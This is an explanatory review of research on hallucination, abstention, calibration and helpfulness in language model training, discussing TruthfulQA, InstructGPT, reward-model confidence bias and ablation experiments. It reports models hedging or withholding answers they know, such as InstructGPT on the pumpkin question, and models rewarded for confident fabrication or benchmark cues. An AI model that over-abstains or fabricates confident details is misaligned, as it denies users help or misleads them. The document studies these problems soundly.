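# Whether truthfulness, abstention and helpfulness conflict in the training of language models

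## How language models are trained, and how truthfulness, abstention and helpfulness are measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask the same model for a bedtime story and for the boiling point of ethanol. The model should make things up for a story, but it should answer a factual question truthfully or, if it doesn't know the answer, say so. Developers can train a model to admit when it doesn't know, but a model that often says "I don't know" may also give fewer correct answers, or less detailed ones.

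### The four stages of training

Language models are first pretrained on a very large collection of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The only objective at this stage is to minimize the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

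This stage produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in lists (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly wrote "George W. Bush", but instead of stopping, it continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

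Supervised fine-tuning teaches that habit. The model trains with the same penalty as before, but now on example prompts paired with responses the developer wants. These responses can include "I don't know", which the model learns to imitate like any other text. The penalty does not measure whether the model knows what a response states, or whether it lacks the answer when the response is "I don't know".

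Preference training scores whole responses. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation needs less compute because it skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. Both methods train the model to give answers that judges prefer, and Verma notes that flattery and padding can fool such judges. A rater who cannot check a scientist's birthplace may well prefer a biography that confidently states one to a biography that honestly leaves it out.

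In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program scores each one, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running tests on code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. Polite phrasing doesn't affect the score, though the program may still check the wrong thing. Much depends on how the program scores abstention. A binary reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A ternary reward gives abstention its own score.

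The stages differ greatly in length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the training timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, with two short follow-up phases, took about 47 days, most of them spent on 5.5 trillion tokens. The other three stages together took about 9 days. Such a model is exposed to most of its facts during pretraining, before the later stages shape how it answers. Lambert expects those later stages to use a growing share of the computing.

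### One objective for novels and encyclopedias

The pretraining penalty does not depend on whether a text is true or what kind of document it comes from. If the model gives "Trieste" a probability of 2% in the training sentence "She was born in Trieste", the penalty is about 3.9 (in natural logarithms) whether the sentence appears in a novel or an encyclopedia.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, lists Wikipedia, Reddit, news articles, books, blogs and scientific papers as typical sources of training text. It uses a mathematical framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. If the training text also includes novels, their plots count as facts.

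None of this means that a pretrained model must confuse the two kinds of writing. The words before a gap carry plenty of hints about genre, and a model that uses the hints predicts better. The difficulty is subtler, and two prompts about an invented person bring it out:

- "Continue this story about Dr Mara Venn."
- "Who was Dr Mara Venn?"

A good continuation of the story might give Dr Venn a limp and a laboratory in Trieste. In reply to the question, those details would be fabricated, and the model should instead say that it knows of nobody by that name. Reference works don't print entries for people their editors have never heard of, so the likeliest continuation of such a question in ordinary text is a biography, and a base model tends to write one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors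 but fails at the pretraining task, which is to match the distribution of text.

### Hallucination, truthfulness, helpfulness and calibration

A *hallucination* is a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or has no support. Stories don't count, because they aren't presented as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) makes the definition exact by requiring a reference world, which is a specified body of truth to check each claim against, with a rule for settling conflicts between sources. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false in that world. In the paper's example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for his address, it replies that he is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summarising documents would call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the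 source, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would not.

The reference world is the story for the story prompt and the real world for the question. Dr Venn's limp therefore contradicts nothing unless the story said earlier that she walks without one.

Definitions of hallucination differ on claims that are unsupported but not demonstrably false. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim "unknown" and not automatically call it a hallucination. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compare a model's output with its training data and the prompt, so an outdated answer that matches the training data is a factual error, not a hallucination. They also note that invention is welcome in fiction. The wider definition, which covers any claim that is false or unsupported, suits the case of Dr Venn best, because nobody can look up the true birthplace of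 a person who never existed.

*Truthfulness* means not asserting falsehoods, so a model that says nothing is truthful. *Helpfulness* means giving users what they asked for. Researchers measure it by the number of correct answers, the amount of accurate detail, or people's ratings of quality. A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, so a loss of helpfulness in one experiment may have little to do with a loss in another.

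Papers also define truthfulness and helpfulness differently. In *TruthRL*, a paper on training models to abstain, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute a "truthfulness score" that by default equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A model that always abstains scores zero, so the score also reflects a good deal of helpfulness. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) measure helpfulness by whether a model keeps the correct answers it gave before training, and truthfulness by whether it abstains on the other questions.

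*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the answers it gives 10% confidence are correct. Researchers estimate confidence from token probabilities, ask the model to state it, or pose the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Calibration alone does not prevent hallucination, because a model can have a well-calibrated 10% confidence in "Trieste" and still write "Trieste" without expressing any doubt.

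### Three reasons for not answering

*Abstention* means declining to answer, either because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question cannot be answered. These two reasons call for different abilities, since the first depends on the model and the second on the question. A bigger model, or one with a search engine, might supply the middle name of a minor nineteenth-century mayor, but more knowledge would not make an unanswerable question answerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes several kinds of unanswerable question, among them questions to which nobody knows the answer, questions that leave out a necessary detail ("What time does the train leave?") and questions with a false premise ("When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?").

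Dr Venn is a borderline case, because a person who never existed is hard for a model to distinguish from a person it has read nothing about. Bang and colleagues make use of this by combining the names of real creatures into invented ones, such as *Penapis lusitanica*, and asking models to describe the animals.

Refusing a harmful request differs from admitting ignorance, because a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may know the answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for declining on any of three grounds: the query is unanswerable, the model's confidence is low, or answering would conflict with human values. That definition makes sense for designing a whole assistant, but it is too broad for measuring what is lost when a model admits ignorance. A model could abstain more often by refusing more requests as harmful, without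 getting any better at recognising what it does not know.

### Right, wrong and abstained

On a test of short factual questions, let R be the fraction of all questions the model answers correctly, W the fraction it answers incorrectly and A the fraction on which it abstains, so R + W + A = 1. Some tests add a grade for answers that are accurate but not precise enough, and these answers make up a small fourth fraction.

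The term "hallucination rate" is used for three different quantities. Wei and colleagues use it for W, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not fully correct. If no answers are graded partially correct, this equals W / (1 − R), or W / (W + A). It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one.

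The third is the error rate among attempted answers, W / (R + W). Bang and colleagues report this rate. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), another test of factual recall, reports its complement, R / (R + W), as "correct given attempted".

An example shows why these denominators matter. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It is sure of 40 answers, all of them correct, and has a 10% chance of being right on each of the other 60. If it always answers, it gets about 46 right (40 plus 6 lucky guesses) and 54 wrong. A model with the same knowledge and good judgment about when to abstain answers only the 40 it is sure of. An over-cautious model with the same knowledge answers only 25 of those 40. The last two rows of the table add a model that guesses on half of the doubtful questions and a better-informed model that always answers and gets 80 right.

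| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | W | W / (1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 46 | 54 | 0 | 54% | 100% |
| Well-judged abstainer | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Over-cautious model | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| Occasional guesser | 43 | 27 | 30 | 27% | 47% |
| Better-informed guesser | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

The occasional guesser scores worse than the better-informed guesser on W but much better on W / (1 − R). The rankings differ because W depends heavily on how much a model knows, while W / (1 − R) measures how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it does not know the answer. The well-judged abstainer and the over-cautious model both score a perfect zero on both rates, so only R distinguishes them.

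### Two kinds of lost answer

The guesser gives 46 right answers and the over-cautious model gives 25. The difference of 21 combines two quite different losses, so reporting it as a single loss caused by truthfulness would be misleading.

Six of them are *correct guesses given up*. The model had a 10% chance on each of 60 questions and stopped guessing, which removed 54 wrong answers and 6 right ones. No training method could have removed only the wrong answers without giving the model new information, because a model that could tell which guesses were right would have had a better than 10% chance on them. Any model that abstains will lose some correct answers this way. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the user, since someone playing a pub quiz would want the guesses but someone checking a drug dose would not.

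The other 15 are *known answers withheld*, meaning the model abstained even though it could reliably answer correctly. These abstentions prevented no wrong answers, so the user gained nothing from them. This is *over-abstention*, and better training can in principle avoid it.

Researchers have no list of the questions a real model is sure of, so they have to decide what counts as known, and their decision affects which of the two losses an answer counts toward. An and Xu count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before training. By that rule, the guesser knows 46 questions, including 6 it answered correctly by luck. The well-judged abstainer, which answers only the 40 it is sure of, would then keep 87% of the known questions and would appear to over-abstain on the other 6, even though it was right not to answer them.

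Wei and colleagues, in preparing some of their training data, use a rule that overstates the model's knowledge even more. They treat a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if none of 256 sampled answers is correct. If every sample had an independent 10% chance, the probability of 256 straight misses would be about two in a trillion, so all 60 doubtful questions would pass as within the model's knowledge. (Samples from one model tend to repeat each other, so the real effect is weaker.)

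### Where a conflict could lie

With the losses separated, "does truthfulness conflict with helpfulness?" becomes a question about where the conflict sits.

The conflict could be between the goals themselves. It would then remain even if training and scoring were perfect. For example, a user who cares only about the number of right answers would still value the 6 lucky guesses. Story writing and factual recall might conflict in this way too, if practice at inventing Dr Venn's past made a model more likely to invent a real person's past. The two prompts look different enough that a model could treat them differently, but it has to use the same parameters for both.

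The conflict could instead come from the scoring. A test that counts only right answers ranks the model that guesses above the one that abstains with good judgement, 46 to 40. Training towards that test produces models that guess, even if every user would prefer the one that abstains. One proposed remedy is to use rewards that penalise wrong answers.

The remaining possible cause is the training method. In this case, the scoring favours a model that abstains when it should, but training still produces an over-cautious one, perhaps because it taught the model to say "I don't know" without teaching it when to do so. Researchers can separate these explanations only if they report R, W and A before and after training, and check which questions the model stopped answering.

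## TruthfulQA and InstructGPT: early measurements of truth, informativeness and preference training

In 2021 the best-known language model was GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI. Most tests of its knowledge counted only right answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) scored truth and informativeness separately, which lets us estimate R, W and A. A year later OpenAI used the same test on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that had been through preference training. Today's models are far better, but the two papers set out most of the problems that later work has tried to solve.

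### Questions that attract misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote them to draw out "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model assigns high probability because people often write them. Learning its training text better makes a model more likely to give these answers, such as that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The same model would make fewer arithmetic mistakes like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643.

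Some of the false answers come from fiction. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire in real life, GPT-3 answered that you should invite the vampire home and stake it. When asked what broomsticks can be used for, it answered "flying", although it correctly answered that mops are used to clean floors.

TruthfulQA gives "I have no comment" full marks for truth because the reply states nothing false, even when the model could have answered correctly under another prompt. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful but useless, so Lin and colleagues also scored informativeness, which is whether an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. On a question that has an answer, "I have no comment" gets 0.1 out of 1 for informativeness.

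The table shows their published scores as three shares of all questions. The shares correspond roughly to R, W and A, but the last also includes true but irrelevant replies and empty ones such as "You smash a mirror". The default prompt gave GPT-3 a few trivia questions with answers. The helpful prompt added an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt gave examples of a conspiracy theorist's answers.

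| Who answered | True and informative | False | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters, default prompt | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, default prompt | 18.2% | 79.6% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, helpful prompt | 21.4% | 41.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, harmful prompt | 10.9% | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| One person with internet access | 87% | 6% | 7% |

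TruthfulQA's most quoted finding is that larger models were less truthful, with the share of true answers falling from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest. Much of this drop came from the largest model giving far fewer empty answers, which counted as true. It gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative than the smallest model did. Fewer empty answers can't fully explain the drop, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where an empty reply was impossible. They did better than small ones on control questions, in which Lin and colleagues had changed one to three words to remove the misconception. Both results fit the idea that larger models had learned people's mistakes more thoroughly.

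The helpful prompt, an instruction to be careful, reduced false answers by 37.7 percentage points. Uninformative replies replaced most of them, rising by 34.5 points, while true and informative answers rose by only 3.2 points. Truthfulness nearly tripled with no net loss of right answers, which looks like a good tradeoff.

The model lost few correct answers under this instruction largely because of how the questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues produced 437 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 and discarding any that it consistently answered correctly. A model has few correct answers to lose on questions selected because it has trouble with them. On ordinary questions, the same instruction could lead to the loss of many more correct answers, and TruthfulQA is badly suited to measuring that loss.

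### What happened to the benchmark

Lin and colleagues' finding that larger models are less truthful applies to the models they first tested and is not a general rule. The trend soon reversed. In an appendix on newer models, they report that the largest systems from Anthropic and Google's DeepMind, along with InstructGPT, were improving with size, though slowly.

The multiple-choice version was also flawed, because many of its wrong options were paraphrases of one another. The TruthfulQA team had originally written the answers as references for judging free text (*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). If three of four options are paraphrases of the claim that Walt Disney's body is frozen, a test-taker can pick the fourth without knowing anything about Disney. The original method partly avoided this problem by computing the model's probability for each option separately, but people later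 began showing models all the options at once. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the question hidden.

The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that offers only two choices, but the wording of the choices still hints at which one is true. According to *judging by the cover*, an undated project page from the University of Utah, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is a natural result of asking about myths, since the true answer is often "No, it doesn't". A model can therefore raise its score by learning to favor answers that sound like debunking.

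TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so later models may well have trained on them. A high multiple-choice score today is weak evidence that a model is truthful, and it doesn't measure how often the model abstains when it writes its own answers.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took GPT-3 through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A reward model then learned to predict the rankings. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, its penalty was

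−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If one response scores 2 points above another, the reward model is predicting that a rater would prefer it 88% of the time. Truth enters the formula only through the raters' choices. Finally, an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trained the language model to produce responses with high reward.

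The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and few of them were factual questions. Open-ended generation ("Write a short story where a bear goes to the beach...") made up 45.6% of the prompts used to train the reward model, and brainstorming another 11.2%. Questions to be answered from general knowledge made up 12.4%, and questions about a supplied text 2.6%. Prompts that invite invention thus outnumbered questions by nearly four to one. It is tempting to blame hallucination on this mix, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train a second model on a different one, so their results can't settle the matter. (Whether practice at stories harms factual recall is the subject of the next section.)

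When producing training data, the raters were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They could still favour a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was something like medical or legal advice.

The final guidelines distinguished acceptable invention from fabrication. The model could make up a context when asked to "Write an email to Socrates", but when asked for a polite reply to a real email, it should not make up that the user was busy this time but free next weekend. If someone asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, rather than "It's not totally clear". This last example matters for abstention because it showed raters that vague answers can also mislead.

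### More truth from training that put helpfulness first

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Although InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, it mostly improved truthfulness on the paper's measures.

The clearest gain was on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the response should contain only information from the supplied text. Raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses and 41% of GPT-3's. These rates are shares of all responses, so they are closest to W, although one invented detail could be enough for an otherwise good summary to count as hallucinated.

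The next table again shows the three shares, this time calculated from the automated TruthfulQA scores that Ouyang and colleagues published for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Examples" means a prompt with six sample questions and answers. "Examples and permission" adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model is completely certain. The released InstructGPT is the version whose preference training also included some pretraining text.

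| Model | Prompt | True and informative | False | True but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Examples | 25.1% | 71.6% | 3.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Examples | 27.1% | 48.5% | 24.4% |
| PPO | Examples | 75.2% | 24.5% | 0.3% |
| InstructGPT | Examples | 68.9% | 28.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3 | Examples and permission | 24.2% | 56.2% | 19.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | Examples and permission | 20.6% | 14.8% | 64.6% |
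| PPO | Examples and permission | 58.8% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| InstructGPT | Examples and permission | 31.5% | 39.0% | 29.5% |

When the prompt contained only examples, supervised fine-tuning removed many false answers but mostly replaced them with uninformative ones. Preference training then brought uninformative replies almost to zero and nearly tripled the right answers. Raters did not supply a large body of facts during this stage, so GPT-3 had presumably learned most of the correct answers in pretraining but was repeating myths instead. In that situation, truthfulness and helpfulness improve together, because the user gets the correct answer in place of a popular false one.

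The size of the gain is uncertain. The automated judges were fine-tuned language models, and Lin and colleagues warn that theirs made mistakes on qualified answers and were strongly biased towards calling long answers informative. Elsewhere, Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave about twice as many true and informative answers as GPT-3, and they describe the improvement found by human judges as "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

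Allowing the PPO model to abstain reduced its false answers by 18.9 percentage points and its right answers by 16.4. If the model left its other answers unchanged, about 46% of the answers it gave up were right, compared with 75% of all its answers before. So it tended to abstain on its weaker answers, but it lost nearly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. Some of this loss follows from the wording of the instruction, because "unless you are completely certain" rules out an answer that is 80% likely to be right. The totals don't show how many of the lost answers were guesses and how many the model reliably knew.

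InstructGPT itself fared worse under the same prompt, losing more than half of its right answers and giving more false ones than before. With the instruction but no examples, it did much better, at 49.4% right and 18.5% false. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their PPO models lean towards being truthful and uninformative when permitted to abstain. That fits the PPO results, but the InstructGPT results show that these models had no stable policy on when to abstain, since a few sample questions in the prompt could change their behaviour.

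The InstructGPT models also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the ball's weight and density among the many factors, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the models learned this over-caution in preference training, partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility" and the reward model picked this up.

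### Losses on other tests, and a repair

Preference training also made the model worse at several standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". The figures below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
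| DROP: counting and comparing facts in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. SQuADv2 partly tests abstention, since the model should answer "Not in background" when the passage lacks the information. The single score doesn't show whether PPO damaged the model's ability to abstain or its reading comprehension.

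To recover the lost performance, Ouyang and colleagues mixed updates into PPO that raised the probability of passages from GPT-3's original training data, with eight passages for each response the model was practising on. This recovered most of the loss (last column), and raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one trained with PPO alone. The recovery was less complete without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting, SQuADv2 scores were 64.3 for GPT-3, 43.7 for PPO and 59.9 for InstructGPT.

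PPO already included a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, but in a test on the smallest model, even a hundredfold increase in that penalty did not restore the scores. Changing the training method removed most of the loss, so most of it had come from the method. The change also doubled the training time, and when the prompt contained only examples, InstructGPT gave 6.3 points fewer true and informative answers on TruthfulQA than the PPO model did. One plausible reason is that more practice at imitating web text revives the myths in it.

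### Why raters may reward confidence

The closed-domain result came from tasks where invented content is unusually easy to spot, because the rater has the source document and can check the summary against it. A rater judging a scientist's biography has no such document and would have to look up each date and place.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a rater checks one claim in five. A specific detail earns a response one point if the rater leaves it unchecked or finds it correct, and costs two points if the rater finds it wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns

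0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 2) = 0.46 points

on average, while leaving the detail out earns nothing. Training would favour the guess. If the rater checked every claim, the same guess would lose 1.7 points. Under these assumptions guessing pays until the rater checks about 37% of claims. The raters in this example have no fondness for falsehood, only too little time.

Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, which helps, but to save money they had just one rater judge each comparison in most cases.

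A reward model can also reward confidence itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding a line with a random confidence score to pairs of responses. In one version, the two responses were identical except that one claimed a confidence of 7 to 10 and the other 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the response was a good one or the one that people had originally rejected.

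The language models behaved consistently with this. When asked to rate their own answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10, models that had been through only supervised fine-tuning gave a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ones. This is good evidence about reward models but weaker evidence about people, because Leng and colleagues did not ask human raters to judge the altered pairs. A bare confidence score is also a less usual way to express confidence than "I think" or "I'm not sure". InstructGPT's hedged answer about the pumpkin suggests that raters given different instructions can push a model towards hedging instead.

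Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good responses and low stated confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and corrects the reward during training:

reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the response with its confidence line removed, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model claimed 90% confidence. One that scores a point below average loses 0.8 for the same claim.

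They measured the effect by expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The results for Llama3-8B, a small open model, on common-sense questions were:

| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | Separation of right from wrong |
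|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.589 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.582 |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.557 |
| PPO with corrected reward | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.584 |

The model became much less overconfident without losing accuracy, and its scores on two tests of general helpfulness stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

The last column, which is less encouraging, gives the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties are split evenly, so 0.5 is chance level. Retraining the reward model lowered this probability, and correcting the reward raised it by only 0.002 over ordinary PPO. The models learned to state less confidence overall, but they got little or no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. Abstaining well depends on that ability, so a model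 with low calibration error may still judge poorly when to say "I don't know".

The table also shows that calibration error fell on four of the six tests when Llama3-8B was trained with ordinary PPO and answered directly, although the paper's summary says that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. A model that nearly always states high confidence becomes better calibrated whenever it gets more answers right, even if its stated confidence does not fall.

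### Calibration before and after post-training

A model has to learn to state its confidence, but it has token probabilities from the start, and pretraining pushes them to match actual frequencies. If a certain continuation follows a passage 60% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives it a probability of exactly 60%. In preference training, by contrast, if one answer earns even slightly more reward than another, the reward alone is highest when the model always gives that answer.

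The penalty for drifting from the supervised model limits this only slightly. At the strength Ouyang and colleagues used (0.02), the theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of a response by e⁵, or about 148, if it earned 0.1 more reward than its rival. A preference of 60 to 40 would become one of more than 99 to 1. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it still shifts the probabilities toward reflecting what raters like instead of how often an answer is right.

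GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known case of a model becoming less well calibrated after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options closely matched its accuracy, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

Later work has found the same effect in some other models, but not all. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so that "Trieste" and "She was born in Trieste" count as one answer. Base models were well calibrated by this measure, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models often were not, and the paper traces the change through three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct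 preference optimisation. The paper's explanation is that a base model is calibrated when it can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. After training for anything other than predicting text, a model may be poorly calibrated even if it can make this prediction.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The post-trained versions had lower calibration error than the base versions and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held across model sizes and for all three ways of measuring confidence. Both results can be true because "post-training" covers many recipes, but GPT-4's loss of calibration doesn't apply to every model.

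When calibration gets worse, much of the damage can be undone afterwards. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model as a reference for adjusting the confidence of a post-trained one. With a small Google model as the reference, the calibration error of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, fell from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, the error on medical exam questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%. The adjustment corrects only the confidence score attached to each answer, so the model needs further training to abstain when that score is low.

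## Story writing and factual recall: experiments on whether one interferes with the other

InstructGPT's training included far more open-ended writing than factual question answering. Whether such a mix does harm depends on how well a model separates the two tasks.

### Why the tasks need not conflict

A model's output depends on its prompt, and the training penalty adds up over prompts:

total penalty = Σₓ w(x) · L(x),

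where w(x) is the weight of prompt x in the training data and L(x) is the average penalty on the model's responses to it. The term for "Continue this story about Dr Mara Venn" depends only on how the model responds to that prompt. The term for "Who was Dr Mara Venn?" depends only on how it responds to the question. A model that could set its responses to every prompt independently would reach the lowest total by doing as well as possible on each one. Adding a million stories to its training data would not cost it a single fact.

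A real model can fail to keep story writing separate from factual recall for two reasons. First, some prompts are ambiguous. "Tell me about the night Napoleon lost his hat" could be a history question or a request for a story. Second, the model uses the same parameters for both tasks, so an update that improves its stories also slightly changes its answers to questions. GPT-3's answer on TruthfulQA that broomsticks can be used for flying may be an example of fiction affecting factual answers. Complete separation would be a poor design anyway, because stories also need facts, such as what the harbour looks like in a novel set in Trieste.

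The cleanest test would train two copies of a model on data that differ only in how much fiction they contain, then ask both the same factual questions. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, used a less direct method, altering trained models while they ran. This method can show that a model uses the same internal parts for writing stories and recalling facts, but not whether training on stories caused the overlap.

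### Switching off the parts that matter for stories

The experiments used two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Both pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at one token. Each head and each MLP adds a list of numbers to a running total called the residual stream, and the model uses the final total to predict the next token. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can replace one and leave the rest alone.

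Glazer and colleagues replaced contributions by *mean ablation*. If a(x) is what a component adds when the model processes text x, they substituted

a(x) ← average of a(x′) over a set of reference texts x′.

The component then adds its usual amount whatever the text. This disrupts the model less than setting the contribution to zero, which can push the model into a state it never normally enters. Replacing a whole MLP still did too much general damage, so they split each MLP into quarters. The quarters and attention heads together make about 1,150 candidate components in Llama and 900 in Qwen.

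Glazer and colleagues used two story tests to find the components that matter for creative writing. In Creative Short Story, the model receives three cue words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", and writes a story of at most five sentences that avoids the obvious plot (here, filling up at a petrol station). The score, called surprise, is the average distance in meaning between neighbouring sentences. In CS4, the model revises a story to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and GPT-4 judges the result. They ablated each component on its own, ranked the components by how far each score fell, and averaged the two rankings. The top ten in each model became its "creativity-critical" set.

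They then ablated these components, again one at a time, while the model answered factual questions, 2,000 from TriviaQA (quiz questions) and 2,000 from Natural Questions (real search-engine queries). As a control, they did the same with 200 randomly chosen components.

Ablating several of the ten components made the models more accurate on both tests, and the gains were much larger than those from ablating random components. This is unlikely to be chance, because if the ten were no different from the rest, the probability that even one of them would beat all 200 random components on a given test would be about 5%. The models otherwise worked about as well as before. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 6.395 to 6.414 in Llama and from 6.501 to 6.512 in Qwen, and the length of the answers hardly changed.

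But the gains did not come from all ten components. Glazer and colleagues plot only the components whose gains stood out from the control, and their examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. Some of the components that matter most for stories therefore seem to do no measurable harm to factual recall, so the two abilities overlap only partly.

### What counted as a hallucination

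An answer counted as correct if it matched a reference answer, and any other answer counted as a hallucination. Some of the listed corrections do replace a wrong answer with the right one. Qwen's answer to which country hosted the 2006 football World Cup changed from Italy, which won the tournament, to Germany after the ablation. Llama's answer to a question about the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* changed from Greedo to Jabba the Hutt.

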